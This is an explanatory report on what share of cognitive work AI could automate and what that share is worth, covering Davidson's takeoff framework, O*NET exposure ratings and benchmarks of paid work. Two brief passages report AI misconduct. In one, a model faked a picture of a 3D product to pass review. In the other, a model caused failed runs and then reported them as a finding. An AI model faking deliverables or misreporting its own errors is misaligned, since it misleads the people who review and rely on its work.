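# How much cognitive work AI could automate, when, and what each share is worth

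## What it means for AI to be able to automate a share of cognitive work

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now do some cognitive work, such as writing software, translating and drafting documents. Researchers who study AI's economic effects ask how much cognitive work AI could automate, how soon, and what that would be worth. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Tom Davidson (2023) made this question specific enough to answer with a number. He asked how long it would take AI to go from being able to readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate 100%, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. The median answer from his forecasting model was about three years. Interpreting that answer requires defining the terms in his question.

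### Cognitive tasks, and what "readily" requires

Davidson defines a cognitive task as any part of a job that the brain does or that someone could in principle do remotely. This includes nearly all office work and much of the work in jobs that must be done on site. For example, a plumber does cognitive work when looking at and listening to the problem, choosing a plan for solving it, and deciding from second to second what to do next. Only the physical labour is not cognitive. The category is therefore much wider than remote work, which means jobs that people can do entirely from a computer away from the workplace.

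Job descriptions tend to combine cognitive and physical labour. In *Measuring AI's Economic Reach*, Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga (2026) split "diagnose and repair heating systems", which a US government database of occupations lists as one task, into two. Diagnosis takes judgement but no physical contact, while repair takes little judgement but involves physical work in an unpredictable place. Davidson also wants tasks divided as finely as possible, so that AI either can or cannot do each one and there is no need for partial scores, such as rating it half able to proofread a document.

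"Readily" adds two conditions. It must be profitable for organisations to do the engineering and rearrange their workflows so that AI can do the task in practice, and they must be able to finish those changes within a year if they made them one of their priorities. If a hospital keeps its records on paper and would need three years to digitise them, AI cannot readily summarise its patient histories, even if it is good at summarising. Organisations need not have made the changes, or even want to, so AI could pass the 20% mark while most offices carried on as before.

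Neither condition includes legal permission. Davidson treats regulation as something that can hold back AI's effect on the world after the capability exists. That is reasonable for a measure of capability, but it leaves a serious gap for anyone who wants to know what will happen to jobs. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga estimate that professional standards, statutes and the need for a morally responsible human block AI from 19.6% of US labour time, almost all of it because of the standards and statutes.

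### Performing a task and automating it

Davidson distinguishes between tasks AI could perform and tasks it could automate. AI can perform a task once it is capable enough, which a single running copy can demonstrate. Automating the task also requires enough computing power to run the copies needed to replace everyone who now does it.

The full *Takeoff speeds report* illustrates this with email. Suppose people worldwide write a billion emails a day. One copy of an AI that writes them equally well can perform the task, but AI can automate email only when all the copies together could write more than a billion equally useful emails a day. Automating one task can also raise the number of copies needed to automate another. If people who no longer write emails spend the time programming instead, there is more human programming to replace.

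Artificial general intelligence (AGI), as Davidson uses the term, is AI that could readily perform about all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. It may be one system or many narrow ones working together, and a single copy would qualify. The 100% milestone in his question also requires enough copies to do the work. In his simulations this usually adds less than a year, because computing power for running the systems rarely limits automation. He notes, however, that if AGI takes little compute to train, the world may not yet have enough chips to run all the copies needed.

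### Weighting tasks by their value

A count of tasks would treat proofreading a menu and planning a factory as equals. Davidson instead weights each task by the pay people earn while doing it:

*weight of a task = total pay people earn while doing that task ÷ total pay people earn for all their work*

A nurse who earns $40 an hour and spends 500 hours a year on record-keeping adds $20,000 to the numerator for record-keeping, and every other worker's pay for that task is added in the same way. Davidson bases this on a stricter definition in terms of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of all the goods and services an economy produces in a year. If doing 1% more of a task would raise GDP by 0.02%, the task's weight is 0.02. The two definitions agree as long as the economy allocates labour efficiently, so that pay tracks what an extra hour of each task contributes. Where pay doesn't track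 contribution, the weights are off by the same amount, and unpaid work such as caring for a relative gets no weight.

The weights also need to come from a fixed year, here 2020. When machines make a task cheap, the economy spends a smaller fraction of its income on it, as happened with growing food, and a larger fraction on work that is hard to automate, such as much of healthcare and education. With current-year weights, a fully automated task would soon count for very little, and the measured share could stay flat even as AI automated more tasks.

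The choice of base year is a convention. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* use weights from 2022. A reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* suggested rerunning the analysis with weights from 2000 or 2010, because a task like machine translation may look artificially unimportant today now that it is so cheap and reliable. This worry is fair for any recent base year, since the tasks that computers took over first have already lost much of their weight.

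### Why start at 20%

Davidson calls his starting point of 20% fairly arbitrary, but he thought 5% would be too low. AI could reach 5% through a few isolated successes, such as automating driving, which would be weak evidence of its general ability. He thought 50% would be too late a starting point, because AI might already be transforming the economy by then. He estimated that the AI of 2023 could readily automate less than 1%.

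He also considered timing the change by economic growth instead of task shares, for instance from the year GDP grows by 5% to the year it grows by 30%. This has the advantage that statisticians already measure GDP. But regulation or a shortage of physical equipment could keep growth down even as AI became vastly more capable, and the growth figures would then miss the change in capability. For critics of the 20% mark, he suggests counting backwards from full automation in the same simulations and asking how fast technology and output are growing one, two, five or ten years before it. This removes the starting point but still relies on the 100% milestone.

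### Exposed, profitable, automated, valuable

Published percentages for "the work AI can do" often refer to different quantities. An invented economy shows how far apart they can lie.

Suppose a small island produces goods and services worth $200 million a year (its GDP). It pays $100 million of this to workers (its wage bill), so labour's share of income is 50%, about the same as Davidson's figure for the world. The rest goes to the owners of capital, such as buildings and machines. The wage bill consists of $80 million for cognitive tasks and $20 million for physical labour.

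AI could do, or substantially speed up, tasks for which the island pays $40 million in wages, so 50% of its cognitive work is exposed. Exposure is a judgement about what AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga, for example, ask what it would take for AI to at least halve the time a worker spends on a task. They find that 40.2% of US labour time goes to tasks that are within AI's reasoning ability, need no physical equipment and face no regulatory barrier.

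On the island, $24 million of the exposed work is not worth automating. Much of it is done for only a few hours a week in small offices, where buying the AI, fitting it into the workflow and checking its output would cost more than the wages it saved. The remaining $16 million, or 20% of cognitive work, is profitable to automate. If the firms could make the changes needed within a year, and had enough computing power to run all the copies, the island would be exactly at Davidson's starting point.

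So far its firms have automated half of this work. That half is worth $8 million in wages, or 10% of all cognitive work. The adoption share, which is the share of the work AI could profitably do that firms actually use it for, is therefore 50%. Real gaps can be wider. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga cite an analysis of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in which AI could in theory do 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical jobs, but Claude's actual use covered 33%.

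The gain in output is smaller again. The firms pay $3 million a year for AI that does what they used to pay people $8 million to do, so they save $5 million. The $3 million is a true cost because it pays for labour and equipment that the island could have used for something else. If the displaced workers stay idle, there is no gain. If they find other work worth as much as their old jobs, the island's output rises by $5 million, or 2.5% of GDP. Economists would record this as a 2.5% rise in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital, because the island produces more with the same workers and capital.

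| Quantity | On the island | As a share |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed | $40 million of wages | 50% of cognitive work |
| Profitable to automate | $16 million of wages | 20% of cognitive work |
| Actually automated | $8 million of wages | 10% of cognitive work |
| Gain in output | $5 million a year | 2.5% of GDP |

A journalist could truthfully report AI's reach on this island as either 50% or 2.5%. The dollar value also depends on what is measured. The same automated tenth of cognitive work corresponds to $8 million in former wages, $5 million in extra output and $3 million in revenue for whoever sells the AI. The base of the percentage matters too, since 20% of the island's wages for cognitive work is $16 million, while 20% of its whole wage bill is $20 million. Davidson's rough value for the 20% milestone, about $10 trillion a year worldwide, uses the whole wage bill, which he concedes makes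 it a bit high.

Davidson's question is about the second row of the table. He expects the effects of AI to build up more slowly than its capabilities, because people are cautious and deployment takes time. He allows one large exception, in which AI well beyond human ability removes these delays and most of the impact arrives at once.

### Weaknesses that Davidson concedes

The share is hard to measure. In principle, a researcher would list every task each person does, work out how much of their pay it accounts for, and ask whether AI could do it with a limited amount of engineering. Davidson accepts that this would require many arbitrary judgement calls, but thinks it could still support rough conclusions. He adds that a sceptic can treat the percentage as an arbitrary scale from today's AI to AGI. That may be adequate for a model of technical progress, but the percentage would then no longer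 correspond to a share of wages.

The list of cognitive tasks also changes, so AI that could do every one from 2020 might be unable to do some that people invent later. Davidson replies by treating an apparently new task as a new use of an old task that AI cannot yet do, so the old task becomes more important. He likes this reply but admits that the objection makes him find the percentage "less useful and meaningful". His unease seems justified, because the reply works only if new jobs are recombinations of old skills.

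How disruptive it would be to automate a given share of tasks depends heavily on how quickly it happens. Machines have already taken over perhaps 70% or more of the tasks people did in 1700 without causing explosive growth. Davidson's explanation is that the pace of automation matters as much as the share. In the growth models he uses, automating 90% of tasks raises output per person at least tenfold, because people can all work on the remaining 10% while machines increase output of the rest to match. A tenfold rise amounts to growth of roughly 1% a year if it takes 300 years, and more than 20% a year if it takes ten.

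The measure also doesn't account for how tasks depend on each other. Automating one step of a process often standardises the work around it, which makes the next step easier to automate. An economy that has had 20% of its tasks automated for several years may therefore reach 30% with less capable AI than one that automates all 30% at once.

Whether AI would automate a task also depends on what the AI costs to run. Davidson mostly sets this cost aside, arguing that computing power is already cheap. When he wrote, a leading AI chip rented for about $1 an hour, and by a common but very uncertain estimate, ten of them would match the brain's processing power. That suggests a human-equivalent AI worker would cost about $10 an hour, and the price would probably fall. This is well below what a programmer in California earns, but many of the world's workers earn no more than that. Davidson cautions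 that heavy demand could push chip prices back up, and that the first AI able to do a valuable task might be very expensive to run. In that second case, he writes, the relevant date is when automating the task becomes profitable, which may be well after AI can first do it.

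## Rating job tasks by whether AI could do them

Most published estimates of exposure to AI come from rating descriptions of the tasks that make up people's jobs. Researchers judge whether AI could do each task or greatly speed it up, then add up the answers.

Nearly all of them use the same list. O\*NET, a database that the US Department of Labor maintains, divides about 1,000 occupations into nearly 19,000 tasks. It also holds surveys in which workers report how often they do each task and how important it is. A rater, who may be a person or a language model (an AI system that reads and writes text), reads each description and applies a written rule, known as a rubric. Researchers then turn the ratings into scores between 0 and 1 and average them:

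*exposure of an occupation = sum over its tasks of (weight of the task × score of the task)*

The weights within an occupation add up to 1. To get a national figure, researchers average across occupations, weighting each by its number of workers or its total pay. The rater, the rule and the weights can each change the result a great deal.

### The ratings of 2023

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, gave the method its current form. Most of them were researchers at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Their rubric describes a worker of average skill with a language model that can handle about 2,000 words at a time and has no information about the past year's events. The rater judges whether using the model would cut the time for a task by at least half at equal quality, meaning that whoever receives the work would not notice or care that AI had helped.

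| Rating | Rule | Example from the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | The model cannot halve the time, or the task needs a lot of human contact | Repairing defective products |
| E1 | The model alone can halve the time | Translating text |
| E2 | The model alone may not, but software that someone could build on it would | Prescribing allergy medication |
| E3 | The model would save significant time if it came with a system for reading and making images | Reading text from PDFs |

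They merged E3 into E2 in their analysis. They call the halving threshold somewhat arbitrary and chose it partly because raters find it easy to apply. Another reason for a high threshold was that they expected real savings to fall short of the raters' estimates.

Human raters and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, applied the rubric separately. The human raters were the researchers themselves and contractors who had reviewed the output of OpenAI's models. By the human ratings, a language model alone could halve the time for 15% of tasks (E1), and adding the tasks that needed extra software (E2) raised this to 47%. GPT-4's ratings gave 14% and 56%. Eloundou and colleagues mostly used a measure that counts each E2 task as half a task, which averaged 31% by the human ratings and 35% by GPT-4's. With this measure, they estimated that 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth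 of their tasks exposed, and 19% in occupations with at least half.

These are shares of all tasks, including physical ones, so the exposed share of cognitive work is higher. If a third of tasks were purely physical, for example, 47% of all tasks would be about 70% of the cognitive ones. But a task counts as exposed if AI could halve the time it takes, so a worker whose whole job is exposed might still have half of it left to do.

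The human raters and GPT-4 agreed on whether a task was E1 in 81% of cases, but two raters who each gave the label to a random 15% of tasks would agree about 75% of the time, because most tasks would get the label from neither. The correlation between the human and GPT-4 ratings was only 0.22. They agreed in 82% of cases on whether a task was exposed at all, with or without extra software, compared with about 50% by chance, and the correlation was 0.65. The 2023 ratings are therefore a fairly consistent guide to which tasks AI might eventually affect, but a poor guide to which tasks the AI of the time could speed up on its own.

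### Weighting tasks by time and pay

Eloundou and colleagues usually gave "core" tasks twice the weight of "supplemental" ones when they combined task ratings into a score for each occupation. O\*NET classes a task as core if enough workers say it is relevant to their job and important. These weights may not match the time workers spend on each task, since an important task can be quick and a professor may spend hours on unimportant email.

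The following example has invented numbers. A massage therapist works 35 hours a week on six tasks and earns $52,500 a year.

| Task | Rating | Score | Hours a week | Pay a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massaging clients | E0 | 0 | 24 | $36,000 |
| Asking clients about symptoms | E0 | 0 | 4 | $6,000 |
| Preparing the room | E0 | 0 | 2 | $3,000 |
| Writing treatment plans | E1 | 1 | 2 | $3,000 |
| Keeping treatment records | E2 | 0.5 | 2 | $3,000 |
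| Writing referrals | E1 | 1 | 1 | $1,500 |

If every task counts equally, the scores add up to 2.5 out of 6, so the occupation is 42% exposed. If tasks are weighted by time, 4 of the 35 hours are exposed, or 11%. Those hours account for $6,000 of the $52,500 in pay. The share of pay equals the share of time because the usual wage statistics give one figure for a whole occupation, so the calculation has to value an hour of filing the same as an hour of massage.

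The share of an occupation's tasks that are exposed to AI can differ widely from the share of working time those tasks take. Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks*, found that 44% of massage therapists' tasks are exposed when tasks are weighted as core or supplemental, but that these tasks take up only 16% of their working time. For forest and conservation workers, the share falls from 29% of tasks to about 4% of time, because they spend little time on exposed tasks such as keeping tallies of trees and much more on cutting trees and driving bulldozers. For actuaries, it rises from 37% to 89%, because they spend most of the day on calculation and analysis and only occasionally negotiate terms or testify before public agencies.

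O\*NET records how often workers do a task but not how long it takes each time, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had to estimate the durations. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 pairs of tasks from the same occupation and had it pick the one that takes longer. They then calculated durations that fit the resulting ranking and, given how often each task is done, added up to a seven-hour day. To check the results, they had ten or eleven workers in each of five occupations rank their own tasks. The computed ranking matched the workers' joint ranking about as well as a typical individual worker's did. However, in 64% of occupations no set of durations fit the whole ranking, so they had to drop part of it. A figure like the actuaries' 89% is therefore best read as "most of the job".

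Weighting tasks by time lowers measured exposure for most occupations and raises it for the most exposed. It also changes 11 of the 25 occupations ranked most exposed. Nine of the 11 that drop out are clerical or customer service jobs, such as telemarketers and bookkeeping clerks. The 11 that enter include economists, statisticians and actuaries.

This matters for the value-weighted share because analytical jobs tend to pay well. Suppose an economy consists of one massage therapist and one actuary who earns twice as much. Average exposure is 40.5% using the published task shares, 52.5% using the time shares, and about 65% using the time shares weighted by pay. Two such different occupations exaggerate the effect, but the example shows that counting tasks can understate the value of exposed work even when it overstates the exposure of most jobs.

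### What the ratings of 2026 find

The 2023 scores describe an AI system that is long out of date. Under the rubric, searching the internet and summarising a long document both required extra software, but today's chatbots routinely do both. Researchers still use the scores, and the economist Daron Acemoglu used them to estimate AI's effect on productivity.

The 2023 scores remain a reasonably good ranking of occupations. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) reports new ratings of whether a leading model with the usual tools could do each task to a professional standard. Among cognitive occupations, the new ratings have a correlation of 0.80 with the 2023 scores, so the old scores account for about 64% of the variation in the new ones. The correlation does not show whether the ratings have risen or fallen overall.

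The evidence doesn't settle whether exposure has risen or fallen since 2023. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) kept the halving test but updated the rubric to describe an AI system that can browse the web, carry out tasks in several steps and work in ordinary office software. Seven language models then rated every O\*NET task twice, using the same definitions each time. With only a short set of instructions, their average score was 46.5%, a third above the 34.8% from GPT-4's ratings in 2023. The second set-up added news and research passages on what AI can do, facts about the workplace, and an instruction to split each task into steps and rate it by the step that takes up most of the time. This lowered the average to 31.1%, about a tenth below the 2023 figure.

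Some individual changes are also hard to explain by progress in AI. In a version that Mouchel and colleagues adjusted towards records of how people use Claude, the rating for paralegals rises from 0.53 to 0.86, which is plausible. But the rating for court reporters falls from 0.96 to 0.21, even though AI has not become worse at transcribing speech since 2023.

Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026), in *Global Automation Atlas*, changed the question. Instead of asking whether AI would save time, they had a language model judge whether current technology could credibly take a real share of the labour out of a task, at adequate quality and cost, in a particular country. The scale has four levels:

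- Level 0: technology offers no credible way to reduce the labour.
- Level 1: technology helps, but people still do about as much of the core work.
- Level 2: technology could take over a meaningful part, with people still central.
- Level 3: technology could take over a large part, or nearly all.

Only levels 2 and 3 count as exposed. This definition is closer to Davidson's idea of a task that organisations could profitably automate, because it includes cost as a criterion and excludes tasks where AI could only assist. Like any exposure rating, it is not evidence that any employer has cut labour or plans to. Garg and colleagues estimate that in about half of the exposed tasks, the technology could either replace labour or support the remaining workers, depending on how firms organise the work.

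The exposed share of tasks runs from 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China. The list of tasks is the same everywhere, so the whole difference comes from the model's assessment of local conditions, such as machinery and digital records. In low-income countries, 43% of the ratings would be "exposed" under US conditions but are not under local ones, so US ratings are a bad basis for worldwide estimates. Adding the country ratings improved predictions of firms' reported AI use in 19 of 23 European countries, which is some evidence that the ratings reflect real differences between countries.

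The Atlas totals aren't directly comparable with the others because they cover robots and conventional software as well as AI. Learned AI models are central to about 35% of exposed tasks in the poorest countries and more than 70% in the richest.

### How much depends on the rule

The half credit for E2 tasks is a judgement about how much a speed-up should count today if it depends on software that does not exist yet, so no measurement could settle it. Mouchel and colleagues recalculated the number of US workers in occupations with a score above 0.5, changing only this credit. The 2026 column uses the ratings made with the added passages and instructions, before any adjustment towards Claude's use.

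| Credit for tasks that need extra software or image tools | 2023 ratings by GPT-4 | 2026 ratings by seven models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 million | 13.9 million |
| A quarter | 10.5 million | 23.9 million |
| Half | 36.2 million | 39.0 million |
| Three quarters | 61.5 million | 46.0 million |
| Full | 74.1 million | 48.7 million |

With the 2023 ratings, the share of workers counted as exposed ranges from about 4% to 57%, depending on the credit. The cut-off at 0.5 widens this range because an occupation made up entirely of E2 tasks scores exactly 0.5 at half credit and isn't counted, but any higher credit adds all its workers at once. The share varies less with the 2026 ratings because the newer models labelled only 12% to 24% of tasks E2 or E3, compared with 41% for GPT-4. The newer ratings give a higher share than the 2023 ratings up to half credit and a lower share above it.

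The wording of the rubric also affects the ratings. When Eloundou and colleagues gave GPT-4 a slightly different version, average exposure across 750 occupations was 26% instead of 33%. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) describes a test of eleven versions of a prompt on 5,623 tasks from job adverts. The essential parts were a full rubric, numerical bands for the answer and a step in which the model reasons before it rates. Published studies differ on these points.

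Exposure ratings also depend on which model does the rating. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026), a review from the AI company Cohere's research lab, describes a study in which Yin and colleagues gave the unchanged 2023 rubric to three newer models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Average exposure differed 3.6-fold among them. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), which compares three even newer models on a different rubric, also reports that the level of exposure depends on the model, although the broad relationship with other exposure measures does not. In the Atlas, a second model rated 95% of tasks within one level of the original rating, but agreed on whether a task passed the threshold for exposure in only 75% of cases.

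The ratings are therefore more useful for comparing occupations than for estimating the total share of tasks AI could do. A large enough change in the rating rule can alter how occupations rank, but the total has no stable value. A defensible change in how much credit is given for unbuilt software could reverse a claim, based on ratings alone, that AI has passed 20% of tasks.

### What a task description leaves out

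Raters never see AI attempt the work. In 2023, the human raters mostly judged general activities without knowing which occupation they belonged to, and few had done the jobs in question. Language models used as raters were trained on more text about each job than the human raters had read, but they also rate the work from a one-sentence description.

A one-sentence description of a task, such as taking dinner reservations, can leave out steps that affect its rating. The 2023 rubric includes this task as a worked example, rated E2, with the explanation that booking software already exists and a language model adds little to it. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) rates the restaurant host's version of the task in two ways. A newer rubric, with five levels from no automation to full automation, gave a time saving of 80% to 100%. For the other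 rating, a language model played the host, split the task into steps, and estimated how long each step takes and how much of that time a chatbot would save. That gave 0% to 25%. For instance, updating the waiting list and calling guests back takes a host several minutes, and a chatbot with no connection to the restaurant's systems hardly helps.

The rubric rated at least half of the tasks as offering time savings above 25% in 68.7% of the 857 occupations, compared with 46.6% under the step-by-step method. The lower figure is probably closer to what a chatbot can do for a worker today, but it is still a language model's estimate rather than a test result. Apart from physical work and other inherent limits of a chatbot, the main obstacles Wan and colleagues found were privacy rules and company systems the chatbot could not access. An organisation could remove some of these obstacles within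 a year, so the step-by-step figure may understate what AI could readily automate.

The method also treats a job as a list of separate tasks, which may be its most serious weakness. A massage therapist bases a treatment plan on what she learned from examining the client. AI may write the plan quickly, but only after she has examined the client and put the results into words, and O\*NET does not list that extra step. The method can therefore overstate the time AI would save. It can also understate it, because a firm that automates several neighbouring tasks together can also save the time people spend passing work between them. Eloundou and colleagues wrote that if lists of tasks do not represent how most work gets done, their analysis "would largely be invalidated".

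According to Lund and colleagues, the three models in Yin's study disagreed most about supervisors and about occupations that mix cognitive and physical tasks, and gave stable ratings for purely physical and purely linguistic work. In the jobs where they disagreed most, judgement, relationships and unwritten knowledge also connect the tasks. This suggests that the ratings are least dependable for work such as a plumber's diagnosis or a ward manager's planning. Much of what Davidson counts as cognitive work is of this kind.

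## Testing AI on samples of paid work

Exposure ratings depend on what raters expect AI to be able to do. Researchers can avoid some of that guesswork by testing AI on real work. They collect jobs that professionals have already done for pay, give an AI system the same instructions and files, and ask experienced people to compare its work with the professional's. The pass rate is the share of jobs on which the AI's work is good enough. It is better evidence than a rating, but it does not directly measure the share of cognitive work AI could automate, because it depends on which jobs the researchers picked and how strict the judges were. Someone also has to check the AI's output before it can be used.

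### Office tasks, judged blind

OpenAI designed its test, *GDPval*, to follow the structure of the US economy. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, they chose the mostly digital occupations with the largest total pay. An occupation counted as mostly digital if a language model classed at least 60% of its O\*NET tasks as digital. This gave 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

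Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then built 1,320 tasks from their own past work, about 30 per occupation. Each task consists of a request, usually some reference files, and the product the professional delivered, such as a slide deck or spreadsheet. The published scores come from a subset of 220 tasks, five per occupation, which took the professionals an average of 404 minutes each. Pay determines which occupations are included, but all included occupations count equally, so a GDPval score is not a value-weighted share.

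Other professionals from the same occupation received the request and two or more unlabelled products, then ranked the products. Each comparison took over an hour. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models used a lot of dashes and xAI's Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. Graders also disagreed with each other in 29% of cases, so the scores partly reflect taste.

In the first results, graders rated 47.6% of the products from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 as good as or better than the professional's. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached parity with the professionals by February 2026, but noted that the economic effects of AI remained muted.

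OpenAI has since built GDPval v2, a harder internal version drawn from longer projects in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than its predecessor. That gain doesn't show how close either model is to a professional.

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that GDP is the wrong guide to what a test should cover, because AI's impact is very uneven and many tasks are not valuable enough to justify the price of the best models. Their test leaves out government and real estate and concentrates on fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading. This is a sensible way to find out where the best models will be worth their price, but a poor way to estimate a share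 of all cognitive work, because the sample deliberately favours the work where AI matters most.

### Whole projects for a paying client

Freelance marketplaces offer a different sample, since clients there often buy a whole project. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) assembled 240 projects, mostly by paying freelancers on the marketplace Upwork for examples of their past work. The researchers were from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI. The projects include 3D animation, architecture, audio production, game development and data analysis. On average, a project took the freelancer 28.9 hours and cost $633, but a few large projects raise these averages. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200.

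For each project, three evaluators compared the AI's product with the freelancer's. The AI's product passed if a majority judged that it met the brief as well as the freelancer's did and that a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work.

The evaluators' 94.4% agreement rate is weak evidence that they judged consistently, because nearly all the products failed. Two people who each passed a random 3% of the products would agree about 94% of the time. The better reason to trust the low scores is that many of the failures were obvious. One video, for example, ran eight seconds instead of the requested eight minutes. About 18% of the products had corrupted or unusable files, and 36% were incomplete.

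The best system at launch in October 2025 was Manus, an AI agent (a system that carries out a job in many steps, using tools as it goes). It passed 2.5% of the projects. Those projects were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, so Manus mostly passed cheap ones.

The scores then rose quickly. By mid-2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had passed 15.8% of the projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In the same round of tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 passed 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 6.3%.

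Better models account for only part of this rise. For the mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent a full desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The Center did not report how much each change contributed. The generous set-up is the right one for estimating what AI could readily automate, because Davidson's definition allows an organisation a year to do this sort of engineering.

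### Why the scores began so far apart

In the autumn of 2025, AI could appear close to matching professionals or able to do almost nothing, depending on the test. The same model, GPT-5, beat the professional on 39% of GDPval tasks but passed only 1.7% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

The kind of work probably explains most of the gap. GDPval is weighted towards documents, spreadsheets and presentations, while much of the Remote Labor Index consists of design, video, sound and 3D models. The agents of 2025 were bad at checking such products for flaws, and Mazeika and colleagues trace many failures to this, especially in architecture, games and web development. The few successes included logos, sound effects, written reports and code for interactive charts, which an agent could produce by writing text or generating a single image or sound. Scores later jumped once agents had the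 right programs and a critic to inspect their work, which also fits this explanation.

The length of the projects doesn't seem to explain why models fail at them, even though they took about four times as long as the average GDPval task. The Center for AI Safety found that the success rate on the Remote Labor Index stays flat or rises slightly as projects get longer. On GDPval, by contrast, models win most often on tasks that take a professional under two hours, and less often as the tasks get longer. Length seems to predict difficulty fairly well within one type of work but poorly across types. For example, a skilled musician can quickly transcribe a piece of music, which models still can't do, while models finish some coding in a few minutes that would take a person hours.

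GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also use different standards to judge work, though this probably matters less. A product can pass GDPval by being as good as one professional's, even if a demanding client would have rejected both. The Remote Labor Index also takes the client's view into account, and its evaluators know which product is the reference.

### Right in outline, wrong in detail

In *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026) attribute the disagreement between the two tests partly to the use of custom tasks. They built their own tasks from O\*NET's task descriptions instead. For nine occupations, they had a language model write almost 5,000 workplace requests by combining these descriptions with software tools that an AI system can operate. Each request came with an answer key listing which tools to use, in what order and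 with what settings.

Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, averaged 4.08 out of 5 for following the intended sequence of steps, but got only about 60% of the individual tool calls right. If a job needs three calls and each has an independent 60% chance of being right, all three would be right only 22% of the time. When a simulated user helped, the model followed the sequence better but made more mistakes in the calls.

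The Open Source Economic Index's method is cheap enough to produce thousands of scenarios, but no human takes part. Kimi wrote the requests, simulated the tools and the user, and did the work, and a language model graded the results. When the Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge on the Remote Labor Index, the judge ranked the models in roughly the right order but overstated the pass rates of two new ones by a factor of two to three. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a 3D model, and a grader had to open the 3D model itself to spot the fake. The Open Source Economic Index is therefore more useful for showing where agents go wrong than for estimating how much work they can do.

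*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested models on a small number of tasks that its own staff do, with staff as the judges. Each task has a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet, and a model's score is the percentage it meets. Only a score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. In October 2026 the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

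That does not put them 65% of the way to automation, because the missing requirements may be the hardest ones. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A manager who received this from an employee would have to work out what had gone wrong and have the experiment rerun, however good the rest was.

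The November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested six models on Epoch's work, and none met the employee standard. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's index of general capability. So a leading score on ordinary benchmarks does not guarantee work that a particular employer would accept.

The "none" partly reflects how Epoch chooses its tasks. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. A test that removes tasks once AI can do them will always show AI failing at what remains. The test also covers only one small research organisation, whose work is unusually open-ended.

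### How much time a pass rate saves

Suppose a professional runs the AI, reviews its output, uses it if it is good enough and otherwise does the task by hand. Patwardhan and colleagues model the time this takes as:

*expected time = time to run the AI + time to review + (1 − pass rate) × time to do the task by hand*

On the 220 GDPval tasks, professionals took an average of 404 minutes to do the work by hand and 109 minutes to review an AI product. GPT-5 ran for about 4.5 minutes per task, and 39% of its outputs passed, counting only outright wins. If a professional tries GPT-5 first, reviews the output and redoes failed tasks by hand, the expected time per task is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. This saves 44 minutes, or 11%. GPT-5 alone was 90 times as fast as the professional, but reviewing its output and redoing failed tasks reduce the speedup to 1.12 times.

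Dividing everything by the time to do the task by hand gives a simpler rule:

*share of time saved = pass rate − (running time + review time) ÷ time by hand*

With GPT-5's figures, the second term is 28%, so a model saves time only if its pass rate is above 28%. Below that, running and checking the AI takes more time than it saves. GPT-4o, an older model that won 12.5% of comparisons, would have made the professionals slower.

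| Pass rate | Expected time per task | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 417 minutes | −3% |
| 39% (GPT-5) | 360 minutes | 11% |
| 50% | 316 minutes | 22% |
| 75% | 215 minutes | 47% |
| 90% | 154 minutes | 62% |
| 100% | 114 minutes | 72% |

A model that wins half of its comparisons saves about a fifth of the time on these tasks, which may be one reason parity with professionals on GDPval had no visible effect on the economy. If the professional kept reviewing everything as carefully as before, even a perfect model would save only 72% of the time.

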